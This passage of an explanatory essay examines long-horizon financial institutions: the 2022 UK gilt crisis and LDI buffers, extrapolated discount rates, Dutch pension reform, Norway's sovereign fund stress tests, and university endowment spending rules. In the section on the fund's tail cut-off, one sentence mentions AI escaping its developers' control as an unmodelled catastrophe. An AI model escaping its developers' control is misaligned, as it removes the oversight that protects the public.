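In the funds' defence, their obligations became cheaper to meet as yields rose, and most schemes ended the year in better financial health. Cunliffe reports that more than 40% of British defined benefit schemes were in deficit in August 2021 and more than 20% a year later, before the crisis. Trustees had hedged against falling yields, which would have raised the cost of their pension promises for decades. That was the right risk for a long-term institution to worry about, but they lacked ready cash in one bad week. Some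 in the industry doubt that the week was as dangerous as the Bank thought. Pensions Expert reports that several experts rejected the idea of a widespread collapse of pension funds, and that the Pensions Regulator thought most schemes had sensible arrangements for meeting collateral calls.

The reply is convincing about the trustees' motives but weaker on the consequences, because a shortage of cash can turn into a permanent loss. Suppose the scheme in the table cannot find £9 million, so its LDI fund sells £18 million of gilts when prices are lowest. When yields return to where they started, the promises are worth £100 million again, but the LDI fund's remaining gilts have recovered only to £34 million, against £12 million of debt. Including its other investments, the scheme has £82 million, and its deficit has grown from £10 million to £18 million. If the LDI fund had failed outright, the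 scheme would have had £60 million to meet £100 million of promises.

Without the Bank of England's intervention, many schemes would have lost their hedges against falling yields just before they needed them. That sequence is plausible, since yields fell by more than 100 basis points within hours of the Bank's announcement. Schemes without hedges would have been fine if yields had stayed high, but a trustee who relies on that is betting on interest rates.

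Trustees do not appear to have planned on a rescue, but the Bank of England stepped in when losses exceeded their buffers. American funds rely on future taxpayers to make up a shortfall over decades, while the British funds turned out to rely on a central bank to do it within days. The Bank could help because the trouble was financial and it can create sterling without limit. It could do much less after a disaster that damaged the British economy or the government's credit, because investors would then doubt the gilts themselves.

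Regulators have since raised the buffers a good deal. LDI funds had built enough capital by late 2022 to withstand a rise of 300–400 basis points, and the authorities told them to keep it while they worked out a permanent standard. The Bank of England's *LDI minimum resilience* (2023) sets that standard at a minimum of about 250 basis points, in two parts:

- About 80 basis points for ordinary market risk. This is the 99.8th percentile of the five-day moves in 30-year inflation-linked gilt yields over the previous ten years.
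- About 170 basis points for a crisis, which Bank staff describe as a five-day shock with a return period of 100 years.

The five days match the time within which schemes should be able to deliver cash to their LDI funds. Schemes that take longer are supposed to hold more. The Pensions Regulator also expects a further buffer for day-to-day changes, according to its *Market oversight*, which counts 2,429 schemes with LDI mandates in 2025. Five managers run more than 80% of those mandates by value, so a mistake at one of them could still affect many schemes at once. In *The building blocks of resilience*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden argues that self-insuring with these buffers serves the schemes as well as the financial system, since nobody benefits from losing a hedge in a panic.

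The new standard would have been enough in September 2022, but it is largely based on that episode. The Bank notes that the 170-point shock is similar in scale to the largest five-day move ever recorded, which occurred during the crisis. The same method applied in 2021 would have given a much smaller number. The ordinary part of the standard uses the 99.8th percentile of ten years of data, or about 2,500 trading days, so it depends on roughly the five worst readings. Most of those probably date from the crisis and will drop out of the window in the autumn of 2032.

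A 1-in-100-year shock may well arrive during 50 years of pension payments, though the ordinary buffer held on top of the protection against such a shock makes this less alarming. Holding much more would also reduce returns for pensioners, because money kept ready for a crisis earns less.

### Beyond the last traded maturity

Very few investors trade bonds or swaps that run for more than 50 years, but a 20-year-old who joins a fund today may be drawing a pension in 70 years. Regulators therefore extend the curve of market discount rates by formula. A common method takes forward rates, which investors agree today for loans that start in the future, and moves them towards a fixed level called the ultimate forward rate.

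European Union insurance rules still work this way. They use market rates for euro payments up to 20 years ahead, then move towards the ultimate rate over the following 40 years (Insurance Asset Risk 2021). The ultimate rate is the average of past real interest rates plus the European Central Bank's 2% inflation target, and it can change by no more than 0.15 percentage points a year, according to the actuarial firm Addactis. It will stay at 3.30% for 2027 (EIOPA 2026).

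A convention of this kind can matter a lot for a single distant payment. Take €1 million due in 60 years, and suppose that the market rate for the first 20 years is 3%. If the remaining 40 years use 3.30%, the payment is worth about €151,000 today. If they use 2.5%, it is worth about €206,000. No market can settle which is right, so the choice rests with a regulator's formula. (The actual rules approach 3.30% gradually, which makes the effect smaller.)

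A similar rule took effect overnight for Dutch pension funds and insurers on 2 July 2012, and Jansen used the surprise to measure its effects. The new discount curve used market rates for maturities up to 20 years, then blended the 20-year rate with a fixed ultimate rate well above market rates. Reported liabilities fell and became more sensitive to the 20-year rate and less sensitive to longer ones. Jansen found that the funds and insurers cut their holdings of the longest bonds by €9.42 billion, or 30%, and added €17.29 billion of bonds with maturities near 20 years. Institutions closest to their solvency limits changed their holdings the most. The selling raised the Dutch government's 30-year yield by about 20 basis points.

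Neither the ages of the funds' members nor the dates on which pensions were due had changed. The funds had been hedging the regulator's curve all along, and once 40-year market rates had less effect on that curve, many fund managers paid less attention to them. This is the clearest case in the pension fund evidence so far of a rule setting how far ahead long-lived institutions manage.

The Netherlands has since abandoned the fixed ultimate rate for its pension funds. An official committee, de Vries, Aalbers and colleagues (2022), in *Advies Commissie Parameters*, concluded that the market for euro swaps was liquid enough to supply rates up to 50 years. Beyond that point it recommended a constant forward rate taken from the market:

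f = (50 × y₅₀ − 30 × y₃₀) / 20

y₃₀ and y₅₀ are the market rates for 30 and 50 years, and f is the rate they imply for lending between year 30 and year 50. The new method took effect on 1 January 2023 and lowered the average fund's funded ratio by 0.4 percentage points, according to *Masterclass Parameters*, a briefing for the industry by Lever, Vellekoop and de Groot (2023).

Moving the starting point from year 30 to year 50 makes the formula much less important. For the years beyond 50, the committee compared the 0.90% rate that the market implied in June 2022 with the 1.28% that the old method would have used. For a fund with young members, the total liability differed by 0.095%. A payment due in year 80 would differ by about 11%, but payments that distant make up so little of the liability's present value that the total barely changes. An actuary can reasonably ignore the difference,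 but this also means that a pension fund's accounts could include almost any assumption about the 2100s without anyone having to defend it.

### The new Dutch contract

Under the old contract, a Dutch pension fund owed its members a stated pension and had to hold enough to cover it. A law passed in 2023 instead gives each member a personal share of the fund's assets, and their pension rises and falls with investment returns. Funds can also keep a shared reserve. All of them must convert by January 2028. Thirty funds with about 10 million members and roughly €500 billion in assets had done so by 1 January 2026, according to the Dutch central bank's *Toezicht pensioentransitie 2026* (2026). More than €900 billion is due to follow on 1 January 2027, including about €530 billion from ABP, according to Global Finance's *Europe's Long-Bond Market Faces €1.6T Dutch Pension Shock* (2026).

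The reform probably lengthens the investment horizon for young members' savings. Under the old funding test, a fund had to consider this year's interest rates even when investing for people who would not retire for 40 years. European Pensions' *Dutch pension reform set to ripple through international interest rate markets* explains that funds can now put younger members' money mainly into shares and keep bonds and swaps for older ones. Younger members have time to wait out a crash in share prices before they retire.

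The fund's horizon as an institution gets shorter because it no longer has to value a fixed debt due in the 2070s or hold assets that match it. Early trading fits this. Central bank figures cited by Global Finance show that Dutch funds bought nearly €34 billion net of swaps maturing within 25 years and sold more than €12 billion of longer ones. De Vries and colleagues had thought Dutch funds were too small a part of the European market to noticeably affect long-term rates, but the bank ING expects the funds' selling to keep pushing 30-year rates up.

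The reform also changes who pays for a disaster. A fund that owes no fixed sum cannot become insolvent in the old sense, and it has less need of the long hedges that can produce sudden demands for cash. Members instead bear any losses that the shared reserve does not absorb. *Dutch pension funds hit by war and falling interest rates* (NL Times, 2026) reports that war in the Middle East and lower interest rates had already reduced pension growth for millions of members of converted funds in the first quarter of 2026. Passing losses to members is more honest than offering a guarantee that nobody could honour in a severe catastrophe. But pension funds were among the few parties with a financial reason to care how the 2070s turn out, and they lose that reason when they no longer promise a particular sum for that decade.

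Funds must still look far ahead when they tell members what to expect. The official scenarios they use run for 60 years, far longer than most institutional investors' tests. De Groot points out in the industry briefing that even 60 years leaves part of a young member's retirement uncovered. In her comparisons of the old and new contracts, a "bad weather" pension is the 5th percentile of outcomes, the same cut-off as in Aon's projections for Nebraska.

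The committee that designed the scenarios let market volatility vary at random, partly because changes in climate, trade and geopolitics could make the future more uncertain than the past. It conceded that nobody can predict economic upheavals that people have not yet thought of. The 60-year projections use 18 years of historical data, from July 2004 to June 2022, ending three months before the gilt crisis.

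## Norway's sovereign wealth fund: a 3% spending rule and stress tests that leave out the worst

Norway's sovereign wealth fund never made the kind of fixed promises that Dutch pension funds are giving up. Although its official name is the Government Pension Fund Global, it pays no pensions and owes nobody a stated sum. The state puts its oil and gas income into the fund, which invests the money abroad, and the government takes out a small share each year for the national budget. Because the fund has no liabilities to value, it has no funded ratio and needs no discount rate. A spending limit determines how much of the money goes to the present generation and how much to later ones.

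Norway made its first deposit in the fund, just under 2 billion Norwegian kroner (NOK), in May 1996. By 30 September 2026 the fund was worth NOK 22,014 billion, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2.4 trillion in August, according to DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026). Norges Bank Investment Management, a unit of the central bank, runs it under a mandate from the Ministry of Finance. The mandate puts about 70% of the money in shares. Most of the rest is in bonds, with a little in property and renewable energy. The mandate also requires the managers to stay close to a benchmark index of global shares and bonds.

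### Spending only the return

Norway's fiscal rule lets the government spend no more than 3% of the fund a year, apart from temporary overruns in a crisis. Nicolai Tangen, chief executive of Norges Bank Investment Management, explains in *The Finance Speech* (2026) that 3% is the return the fund expects after inflation, so Norway spends the return and leaves the principal alone.

If W is the value of the fund this year, r its return after inflation and s the share that the government spends, then

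next year's fund = W × (1 + r − s)

If the fund's real return and spending rate are both 3%, it keeps its real value forever. A fund of NOK 22,000 billion can then pay out NOK 660 billion a year in today's money, both now and in 2126. Discounting at 3% gives the same result, because NOK 660 billion a year forever has a present value of NOK 22,000 billion at that rate. Like the American pension funds, Norway relies on an expected return, though a much lower one.

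If the government keeps spending 3% of the fund's value each year but the return is not 3%, generations no longer receive the same amount. The sums below are in today's money and exclude new deposits.

| Return after inflation | Yearly spending now | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | NOK 660 billion | NOK 488 billion | NOK 242 billion |
| 3% | NOK 660 billion | NOK 660 billion | NOK 660 billion |
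| 4% | NOK 660 billion | NOK 890 billion | NOK 1,785 billion |

A disappointing return hurts later generations most, but the fund survives if governments cut spending as it shrinks. If the return were 2% and every government still spent NOK 660 billion a year, the money would run out after about 55 years.

Spending the same sum each year would also give later generations a smaller share of national income. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* puts spending from the fund in 2026 at 12.6% of mainland GDP, which leaves out the oil industry, and treats growth of 1.7% a year as close to normal. If the economy grew at that rate and spending from the fund stayed the same, that share would fall to about 5.4% in 50 years. The usual defence is that later Norwegians will be richer and need the money less. The British Treasury includes a growth term in its discount rate for the same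 reason.

For now, the fund receives oil and gas income as well as investment returns. DW reports that this income is projected to be €63 billion in 2026, or nearly NOK 690 billion at the article's exchange rate, which is more than the government plans to withdraw. The spending rule will come under more strain once the oil runs low.

Governments have lately stayed below the limit. The government planned to spend NOK 579.4 billion in 2026, equal to 2.8% of the fund and 26.8% of budget expenditure, according to its *Fiscal policy in 2026*. For 2027 it proposed NOK 608.4 billion, or 2.7%, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). The parties that passed the budget then added NOK 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The Ministry of Finance wants spending to be clearly below 3% in good times so that the state has a buffer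 in bad times, according to Moja Norwegia's *Norwegian government wants to amend the budget*.

A 7% fall from the fund's September value would be enough to use up that buffer, because spending of about NOK 616 billion is 3% of a fund worth NOK 20,500 billion. Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reported in early November that the fund had lost about 8% of its value, more than $160 billion, in little over four months. The fund's own stress tests include falls several times as large.

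### How a story becomes a loss

The fund publishes these tests every year. For the January 2026 edition, *Stress testing*, analysts at Norges Bank Investment Management first applied the price movements of past crises to the portfolio as it stood at the end of 2025. A repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would cost the fund 29.8% in ten months, the interest-rate rises of 2022 would cost 19.8%, and the first two months of the Covid pandemic 13.3%. The analysts also calculated expected shortfall from weekly data, which start in January 2007 and so include one great financial crisis but no depression or world war.

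Because the next crisis may not resemble past ones, the analysts also write scenarios of the future and estimate the losses. They translate each scenario into changes in five quantities: dividend growth, the equity risk premium (the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds), expected inflation, real interest rates, and the term premium (the extra yield for lending over a long period). They base the size of each change on comparable past episodes, models and other evidence, and check that the changes are consistent with one another. They then estimate how strongly each type of asset would respond and compare the resulting prices with today's to find the loss.

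A textbook formula, simpler than the fund's own models, shows why modest changes can produce large losses:

share price = next year's dividend / (real interest rate + equity risk premium − dividend growth)

Suppose a share will pay a dividend of 2, the real interest rate is 2%, the premium is 3% and dividends grow by 3% a year. The price is 2 / (0.02 + 0.03 − 0.03), or 100. If investors then lose faith in a technology, expect growth of only 2.5% and demand a premium of 4%, the price falls to 2 / (0.02 + 0.04 − 0.025), or 57. If central banks respond by cutting the real interest rate to 1.5%, the price recovers to 67. This year's dividend has not changed. Most of the loss comes from investors' revised views about later decades, and this is one way the market value of a share portfolio depends on the distant future.

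The January 2026 edition describes four scenarios. In the AI correction, heavy spending on AI fails to raise productivity, investors cut their forecasts, and the damage spreads as people feel poorer and funding markets tighten. In the fragmented world, the global economy splits into blocs that impose tariffs on each other and restrict foreign investment, which permanently lowers company profits. The regional debt crisis starts when investors stop regarding one region's government bonds as safe. In the extreme weather scenario, harvests fail at the same time in two major food-producing areas and food prices jump.

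| Change in value | AI correction | Fragmented world | Regional debt crisis | Extreme weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | −53% | −49% | −39% | −24% |
| Bonds | +10% | −5% | −15% | −10% |
| Property and infrastructure | −16% | −27% | −34% | −21% |
| Whole fund | −35% | −37% | −32% | −20% |
| Whole fund, NOK billion | −7,439 | −7,799 | −6,885 | −4,272 |

Bonds cushion the fall only in the AI correction scenario, and only because the analysts assume that central banks will cut rates. In the other three scenarios, nearly all assets fall together. Norges Bank Investment Management warns that several scenarios could happen at once and cause larger losses than any of them alone. After the AI correction, 3% of the fund would be about NOK 415 billion. If the government kept spending NOK 579 billion a year, as in 2026, it would be withdrawing 4.2% of the fund annually.

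Some press reports give a much smaller loss for the AI case. DW in August 2026 quoted a specialist who put it at around 18%, and AsianInvestor mentions a 29% fall in the fund's shares. Both numbers come from the previous year's edition of Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*, which used the portfolio of December 2024. Norges Bank (2026), the central bank, lists 18% and 35% side by side as the results of successive tests in a letter to the Ministry of Finance. The analysts made the story harsher because AI spending had grown and the largest companies made up more of the market. (One table in the newer edition still carries the older year in its heading, which cannot have helped.)

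The estimated loss thus almost doubled in a year in which nothing went badly wrong. The loss in the debt crisis scenario fell from 40% to 32% because the analysts now assumed a crisis confined to one region. These results measure the portfolio's sensitivity to scenarios the analysts chose. Differences between years mostly reflect changes in those scenarios.

### The tail cut-off

The stress tests cover a "short to medium-term" horizon, which the previous edition defined as up to five years. The document's longest view is a chart of ten-year returns since 1900 for a hypothetical portfolio of shares and bonds. Although the fund is meant to last forever, it publishes no test as long as CalPERS's 30-year simulations.

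The analysts choose the stress-test scenarios from a longer list, weighing how likely each one is together with how much damage it would do. They acknowledge that this leaves out some scenarios with "catastrophic impact but very low probability", as well as likely events with little impact. They set the cut-off by judgement, without stated odds like those Dutch pension funds have to meet. The published scenarios do not include probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the analysts stop at a 1-in-50-year event or a 1-in-1,000-year one.

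The approach is reasonable for a manager who must choose four scenarios. If the analysts simply multiplied probability by loss, a weather shock that costs 20% of the fund and has a 1-in-20 chance each year would have an expected cost of 1% of the fund a year. An event that destroys the whole fund and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year would have an expected cost of 0.1%, so the weather shock would be chosen ahead of it.

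But multiplying probability by loss doesn't show whether the fund could recover. Over a century it could expect about five of the weather shocks, and would probably recover from each. It would also have a 9.5% chance of the event that destroys it. Norges Bank writes in its letter that permanent loss is the risk that matters most to a long-term investor. By that standard, a method that leaves out improbable catastrophes leaves out some of the most relevant cases.

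The treatment of AI is the clearest example. In the January 2026 edition, the danger is that AI turns out to be less useful than investors hoped. The previous edition gave other reasons for the disappointment, including regulation, technical setbacks and scarce supplies. Neither edition includes a scenario in which AI works well and causes a disaster, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control. The method would also struggle with the early stages of such a scenario, because AI companies that were moving dangerously fast would have rising profits and share prices, which would register as gains in a model driven by dividends and risk premiums until the harm arrived.

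The fund's formal limit on tail risk also leaves out a collapse of the whole market. The central bank's board requires that the fund's expected shortfall relative to its benchmark index stay within 3.75 percentage points a year, and at the end of 2025 the expected shortfall was about 1 point. The limit stops the managers from doing much worse than the market, but if the market and the fund both lost 90%, the managers would be well within it.

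### Tangen's speech

In August 2026, at an annual political festival in Arendal, Tangen said the fund could disappear, and that in today's world this was "fairly likely". That would be worse than any of the published scenarios. He argued that no country in history has held on to a large financial fortune for long. Spain squandered its American silver and gold on wars and foreign creditors, and Britain sold much of its overseas wealth to pay for the First World War.

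Norway has lost such a fund before. In 1904 it set up a State Reserve Fund, with a place in the constitution, "to avert dangers to the realm" or to help after a national disaster. Its managers bought British, French and German government bonds, which investors then thought as safe as US Treasury bonds are now. The bonds lost much of their value after war began in 1914. The state closed the fund in 1925, after what Tangen called "unrealistic accounting" had kept it formally afloat for a time.

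This is a more troubling precedent than the Spanish one. The State Reserve Fund was meant for catastrophes, but a war ruined it because its assets were claims on the countries that were fighting. Today's fund is far more diversified, with shares in thousands of companies, but Norges Bank concedes that this will not protect it against upheavals that hit many markets at once.

Tangen then imagined a repeat of the Great Depression, set off by the collapse of an AI bubble during a trade war between the United States and China. He assumed shares would lose at least 80%. Shares are about 70% of the fund, or NOK 15,400 billion, so the loss would be more than NOK 12,000 billion and the fund would be worth less than NOK 10,000 billion. The fiscal rule would then allow spending of about NOK 290 billion a year, half of what the 2026 budget takes from the fund. The shortfall of NOK 289 billion would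 equal the defence budget and the running costs of every hospital in Norway combined.

He expected a prolonged slump to do more harm than a quick one. Tax revenue would fall and spending on unemployment benefits would rise just as the fund paid out less, and governments would be tempted to break the rule for five or ten years. A government that kept taking out NOK 579 billion a year would be spending 6% of the shrunken fund. If the fund earned 3% a year after inflation, it would run out in under 24 years.

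Tangen thought a full depression less likely now than in 1929, because central banks have tools they lacked then. He also pointed out that if the fund shrank to NOK 10,000 billion, it would only be back to its 2019 size. Over the past 15 years the fund's shareholdings had returned 14% a year in kroner, against the 7% the managers expected in 2010, and he attributed this "largely" to luck. The next day the fund announced a 9.4% return for the first half of 2026, its largest ever half-year gain in kroner, as IPE (2026) reported.

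Tangen discussed the worst cases only briefly before moving on to more likely scenarios. He said a nuclear war or biological terrorism would make a financial fund worthless to Norwegians, who would then have "entirely different concerns".

### Neglect, or a division of labour

There is a good argument behind that remark. Planning a portfolio for a disaster that makes money useless would be a waste of time. The fund also belongs to a state, which has an army, a health service and emergency planners. Norway declared 2026 its year of "Total Defence", a campaign to prepare the whole society for war and crisis, and its 2026 budget includes NOK 85 billion in support for Ukraine. Withdrawals from the fund pay for about a quarter of the budget. In that sense the fund already helps pay for preventing disasters, and elected politicians choose which ones.

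Norges Bank gives another reason for the fund to pursue only financial goals. Foreign governments could tax, freeze or confiscate its assets, and a state-owned fund may be more exposed to this than a private investor. The bank therefore wants other countries to see the fund as a financial investor with a financial objective. They might find it easier to treat the fund as an enemy if it visibly pursued Norwegian security policy.

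The division of labour works less well for disasters that leave survivors. After a pandemic much deadlier than Covid, or a war that closed some stock markets for years, Norwegians would be like the poor survivors in Freeman and Groom's argument and would need savings more than they do today. The managers could usefully test which of the fund's assets would survive. Yet the selection rule can leave out these cases as well as those in which money is useless, and Tangen's remark is justified only for the latter.

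It also leaves a gap in prevention. Norway's parliament can build shelters and stock vaccines, but it cannot pass laws for a company in California. The fund owns shares in many such companies, so it can vote at their meetings and publish what it expects of them on AI. If the ministry sees catastrophe as its own job and the fund sees itself as purely financial, it might be that nobody asks how the fund could use those shares to reduce the danger.

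Norges Bank may do some of this work without publishing it. Its letter describes a separate set of geopolitical scenarios that put "particular emphasis on outcomes with low probability but large potential consequences". Staff attach probabilities to the possible courses of events and review them every quarter, and they run crisis exercises with the Ministry of Finance to see whether the mandate leaves enough room to act. The managers therefore do think about events that their published tests omit, but the details are secret, the scenarios are about geopolitics, and the probabilities rest partly on market prices, which are a poor guide to events that markets have never priced.

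The charge of neglect seems too strong, because the managers know that their stress tests leave out the worst cases and have written down why, and the chief executive voluntarily raised those cases in public. The managers could fill the gap by publishing a scenario in which a pandemic or a war permanently destroyed half the fund. This would take analysts a few weeks, and Norwegians could see whether they would still have savings after a disaster that they survived.

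### A warning without a sale

In February 2026 the Ministry of Finance asked Norges Bank, the central bank, about the dangers of geopolitical conflict and of the growing weight of a few companies in the fund's share index. Norges Bank replied on 1 September, three weeks after Tangen's speech, with *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026).

Tangen (2026) told a parliamentary committee in May that the fund's ten largest holdings, seven of them American technology companies, made up 21.3% of its shares at the end of 2025, more than ever before. Other companies also owe part of their share price to hopes for AI. Digi.no's *Tangen* quotes him, in Norwegian, as saying in August that "now there is one thing" that can sink much of the portfolio.

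Norges Bank sets out the risk at length and then advises against any cap on the weight of a country, an industry or a company. It gives several reasons:

- Market weights reflect investors' combined judgement of companies' prospects, and a cap could make the fund miss the best performers. In the bank's analysis of returns since 1994, tighter caps on single companies consistently produced lower returns.
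- Somebody would have to decide how much concentration is too much, and trading to stay under the cap costs money.
- AI cuts across the usual industry categories, so a cap on technology shares would catch only part of the exposure.
- A cap on a company applies to a legal entity. If the company split in two, the fund could own both halves in full and be just as exposed.

The last two points are strong. The first rests on a period that Tangen himself calls abnormal, when the biggest companies did so well that any cap would have looked like a mistake. In the American market, concentration peaked in the late 1960s and around 2000, and about a decade of weak returns followed each peak. Norges Bank mentions both, but finds only modest differences overall between periods that began with high concentration and those that began with low concentration, and thinks there are too few cases for a firm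 conclusion.

The bank concludes that the risk "must be accepted as a feature of a market-weighted index". It also rejects reducing concentration through the managers' limited freedom to depart from the index. It suggests only that the ministry consider putting more money into assets not traded on stock exchanges, slowly and after a thorough review.

In a separate letter on bonds, the bank proposed cutting government bonds from 70% to 50% of the fund's bond index and adding American corporate bonds and mortgage-backed securities, according to Wai (2026), in *Norges Bank slashes exposure to US government bonds*. Despite the headline, the letter is advice, which the ministry can decline. The change would also do little about AI. In the fund's test a year earlier, long-dated government bonds gained 12% and corporate bonds 10% in the AI correction, while in the debt crisis government bonds lost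 25% and corporate bonds 17%. The proposal looks more like protection against a government debt crisis.

Norges Bank issued a warning but kept its shares. This is weak evidence of indifference, because the fund's managers have very little room to do otherwise. Karin Thorburn, a finance professor who served on a government panel on the fund, told DW that they have "almost no room to deviate from the index or actively hedge". She thinks the government is wise not to bet against the market. The politicians who could loosen the mandate show little wish to. *Frykter ikke boblesprekk* (Nag and Gjerde, 2026) reports finance minister Jens Stoltenberg's view that the fund has to go along with both the upturns and the downturns.

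Knut Kjær, the fund's first chief executive, disagrees and calls the present mix needlessly vulnerable. He wants to cut the American share and invest more in climate projects in poorer countries (Tveitdal, 2026, *Oljefondets «far» vil investere mindre i USA og mer i klima*). His proposal would cost the fund a lot if American technology kept outperforming. Over the five years to 2026, the fund earned NOK 1,614 billion from the seven largest American technology companies alone, equal to nearly three years of withdrawals.

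Unlike the British pension funds of 2022, Norway's fund can wait out a crash, because it has no promised pensions to pay and does not need to borrow to hold its shares. Norges Bank says it publishes the stress tests so that people understand that large losses are possible and keep to the strategy if they happen. If share prices collapse, the mandate's rebalancing rule requires the fund to buy shares until they are back near 70% of its value.

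## University endowments: equal treatment of generations, and what happens in a crash

University endowments, like Norway's fund, divide money between people alive now and people not yet born, but they also have to help cover a payroll. *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return* (Blonigen and Lee, 2026) reports that Harvard took $2.6 billion from its endowment in the year to June 2026, nearly 40% of its operating revenue. Few colleges have that much support. The richest 1% of American four-year colleges hold 54% of all endowment wealth, according to *The Political Economy of Elite Endowments* (Tait, 2026).

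### Tobin's principle

James Tobin, an economist at Yale, wrote in 1974 that the trustees of an endowed institution are "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". Hansmann (1990) quotes the passage in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* and says that Tobin was describing how trustees think, without clearly endorsing it. Tobin's trustees assume that the university is immortal and have no preference for the present, so a scholarship in 2126 matters as much to them as one this year. They want to know how much they can spend every year forever.

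To treat generations equally, trustees can spend the return they expect after inflation, as under Norway's 3% rule. If they expect 5%, they can pay out $50 million a year in today's money from an endowment of $1 billion. Tobin added that trustees should not spend now in the hope of future gifts, since spending rises when a gift arrives.

Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, argued that treating generations equally does not justify keeping an endowment's real value constant. Trustees who gave every generation equal weight would spend each dollar where it does the most good. He put the long-run return on endowments at about 4% a year after inflation and growth in American income per head at about 2%. At those rates, a dollar withheld from a student today becomes $3.24 in 30 years, when students are 1.8 times as rich. Hansmann assumes that the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely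 proportional to their income. The later student still gets about 1.8 times as much good from the money, so the trustees should spend less than the return and let the fund grow. Hansmann calls this an argument from efficiency, because it takes from poorer students to help richer ones. Fairness alone might require the reverse, with universities borrowing now and later students repaying the debt.

The chance that the money never reaches later students is a reason to spend more of it now. Demand for a university may collapse, or new technology may make its teaching obsolete, so Hansmann thinks trustees should discount future spending even if they give future people equal weight. In the example above, a 1.9% annual chance that the university closes would cancel the whole gain from saving. That rate implies an expected life of about 50 years, which is hard to believe of Yale, founded in 1701,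 but perhaps not of a small college with few applicants.

### How smoothing works

A university cannot dismiss professors every time share prices fall, so most spending rules respond slowly. Tait cites a 2021 survey in which almost three-quarters of endowed institutions based their spending on an average of past values, usually over three years. Yale uses a different formula:

this year's spending = 80% × last year's spending + 20% × 5.25% × the endowment's value at the start of last year

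The 5.25% is Yale's long-term target. According to Yale University's *Financial Report 2024–2025* (2025), the university then adjusts the result for inflation and taxes, and keeps it between 4.0% and 6.5% of the endowment's value at the start of the previous year.

Suppose an endowment of $40 billion is paying out $2.1 billion a year when its investments lose 30%, and that it earns 5.25% a year afterwards. All figures are adjusted for inflation.

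| Year | Value at start of year | Spending | Spending as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the crash) | $40.0 billion | $2.10 billion | 5.3% |
| 2 | $25.9 billion | $2.10 billion | 8.1% |
| 3 | $25.2 billion | $1.68 billion | 6.7% |
| 4 | $24.8 billion | $1.61 billion | 6.5% |

Spending does not change in year 2, because the formula still uses the value from before the crash. In year 3 the weights alone would give $1.95 billion, a cut of 7%. That exceeds the ceiling of 6.5% of $25.9 billion, so spending instead falls by 20% in one year. Without smoothing, a payout of 5.25% of current value would have fallen by 35% in year 2. Smoothing therefore favours present students after a crash, because the fund keeps paying out more than it earns, and the ceiling limits the resulting loss to later students.

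Over a century, the target spending rate matters more than the smoothing rule, which at Yale used to give last year's spending a weight of 70%. Yale's target was 4.5% when Hansmann wrote and 5% in 1999, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (1999). In Yale Daily News' *Yale's endowment, explained*, the university's Investments Office defends 5.25% as close to long-term market returns after inflation. The earlier 4.5% target was Yale's own estimate of what its endowment had earned over the long run. If the endowment earned that again and paid out 5.25% of its value every year, it would lose more than half its real value in 100 years, not counting new gifts.

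Princeton's average spending rate rose from 4.1% to 4.7% in the decade after a 2006 policy change, and to 5.12% during an expansion between 2017 and 2025, according to TIFF's *A Cautionary Tale?*. The university has since lowered its expected return, so by Tobin's logic it must lower its spending too.

### What endowments did after losses

Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010) tested whether universities follow their own payout rules in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*. A typical rule uses past endowment values, so a loss this year should have almost no effect on this year's payout. Their data cover just over 200 American universities that award doctorates, from the late 1980s to 2009, which includes the technology crash of 2001–02 and the financial crisis. They measured each gain or loss against the university's annual budget, so a 20% loss on an endowment half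 the size of the budget counts as a 10% shock. They compared changes at universities of the same type, public or private, in the same state and the same year.

After gains, universities roughly followed their payout rules. After a loss equal to 10% of the budget, the payout rate was 0.17 to 0.19 percentage points lower than at comparable universities. The 69 endowments whose exact payout rules Brown and colleagues had paid out 0.47 to 0.57 points less than those rules implied. For a $1 billion endowment that should have paid out about $50 million, that is a shortfall of around $5 million at a time when the university was short of money.

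The cuts came almost entirely from universities whose endowments were within 10% of their value on the day the current president took office. Brown and colleagues call this "endowment hoarding", meaning that presidents care about the size of the fund for its own sake and do not want to leave a smaller one than they inherited. Their tests count against two other explanations. Laws then in force in most states restricted spending from gifts that had fallen below their original value, but accounting for those laws barely changed the results. Universities also did not consistently draw more from the endowment when they lost government money, as they would if they used it as a rainy-day fund.

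An endowment loss equal to 10% of a university's budget led to 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track professors in the same year than at similar universities, and a further 6.1% fewer the year after. The number of secretaries and maintenance workers fell by similar amounts, while the number of administrators did not change. Universities with more money in hedge funds and private equity made larger cuts, according to NBER's *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010).

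Trustees could reply that they cut payouts to protect future students, as Tobin's guardians would. That might explain why payouts fell faster after losses than they rose after gains. It does not explain why the fund's value on a president's first day should matter, since that date is irrelevant to future students. But only about 12% of the observations are that close to a president's starting value, and the data end in 2009, so the evidence for the motive is weaker than the evidence for the cuts.

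### Why universities save at all

Brown and colleagues took the idea of hoarding partly from Hansmann, who had asked why a university would save when it could teach more students or charge them less. He checked the usual reasons against Yale's accounts. Yale should have drawn on its savings in the 1970s, because costs rose and government support stopped growing. But its spending from the endowment, after subtracting new gifts, averaged only 2.2% a year from 1971 to 1980. Hansmann conceded that it was a bad time to sell, since the endowment lost nearly half its real value between 1969 and 1982.

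Some of his explanations are unflattering. Donors want to be remembered, and trustees who come from business understand investment portfolios better than academic departments. Universities may also keep endowments because the older ones always have. He took more seriously the idea that an endowment insures a university's survival and its freedom to hold unpopular views. To see how much insurance Yale had, he imagined that it lost all its federal support, which was then about a quarter of its budget. The endowment could have replaced that money for twenty years, or for about eight if Yale used only the unrestricted part.

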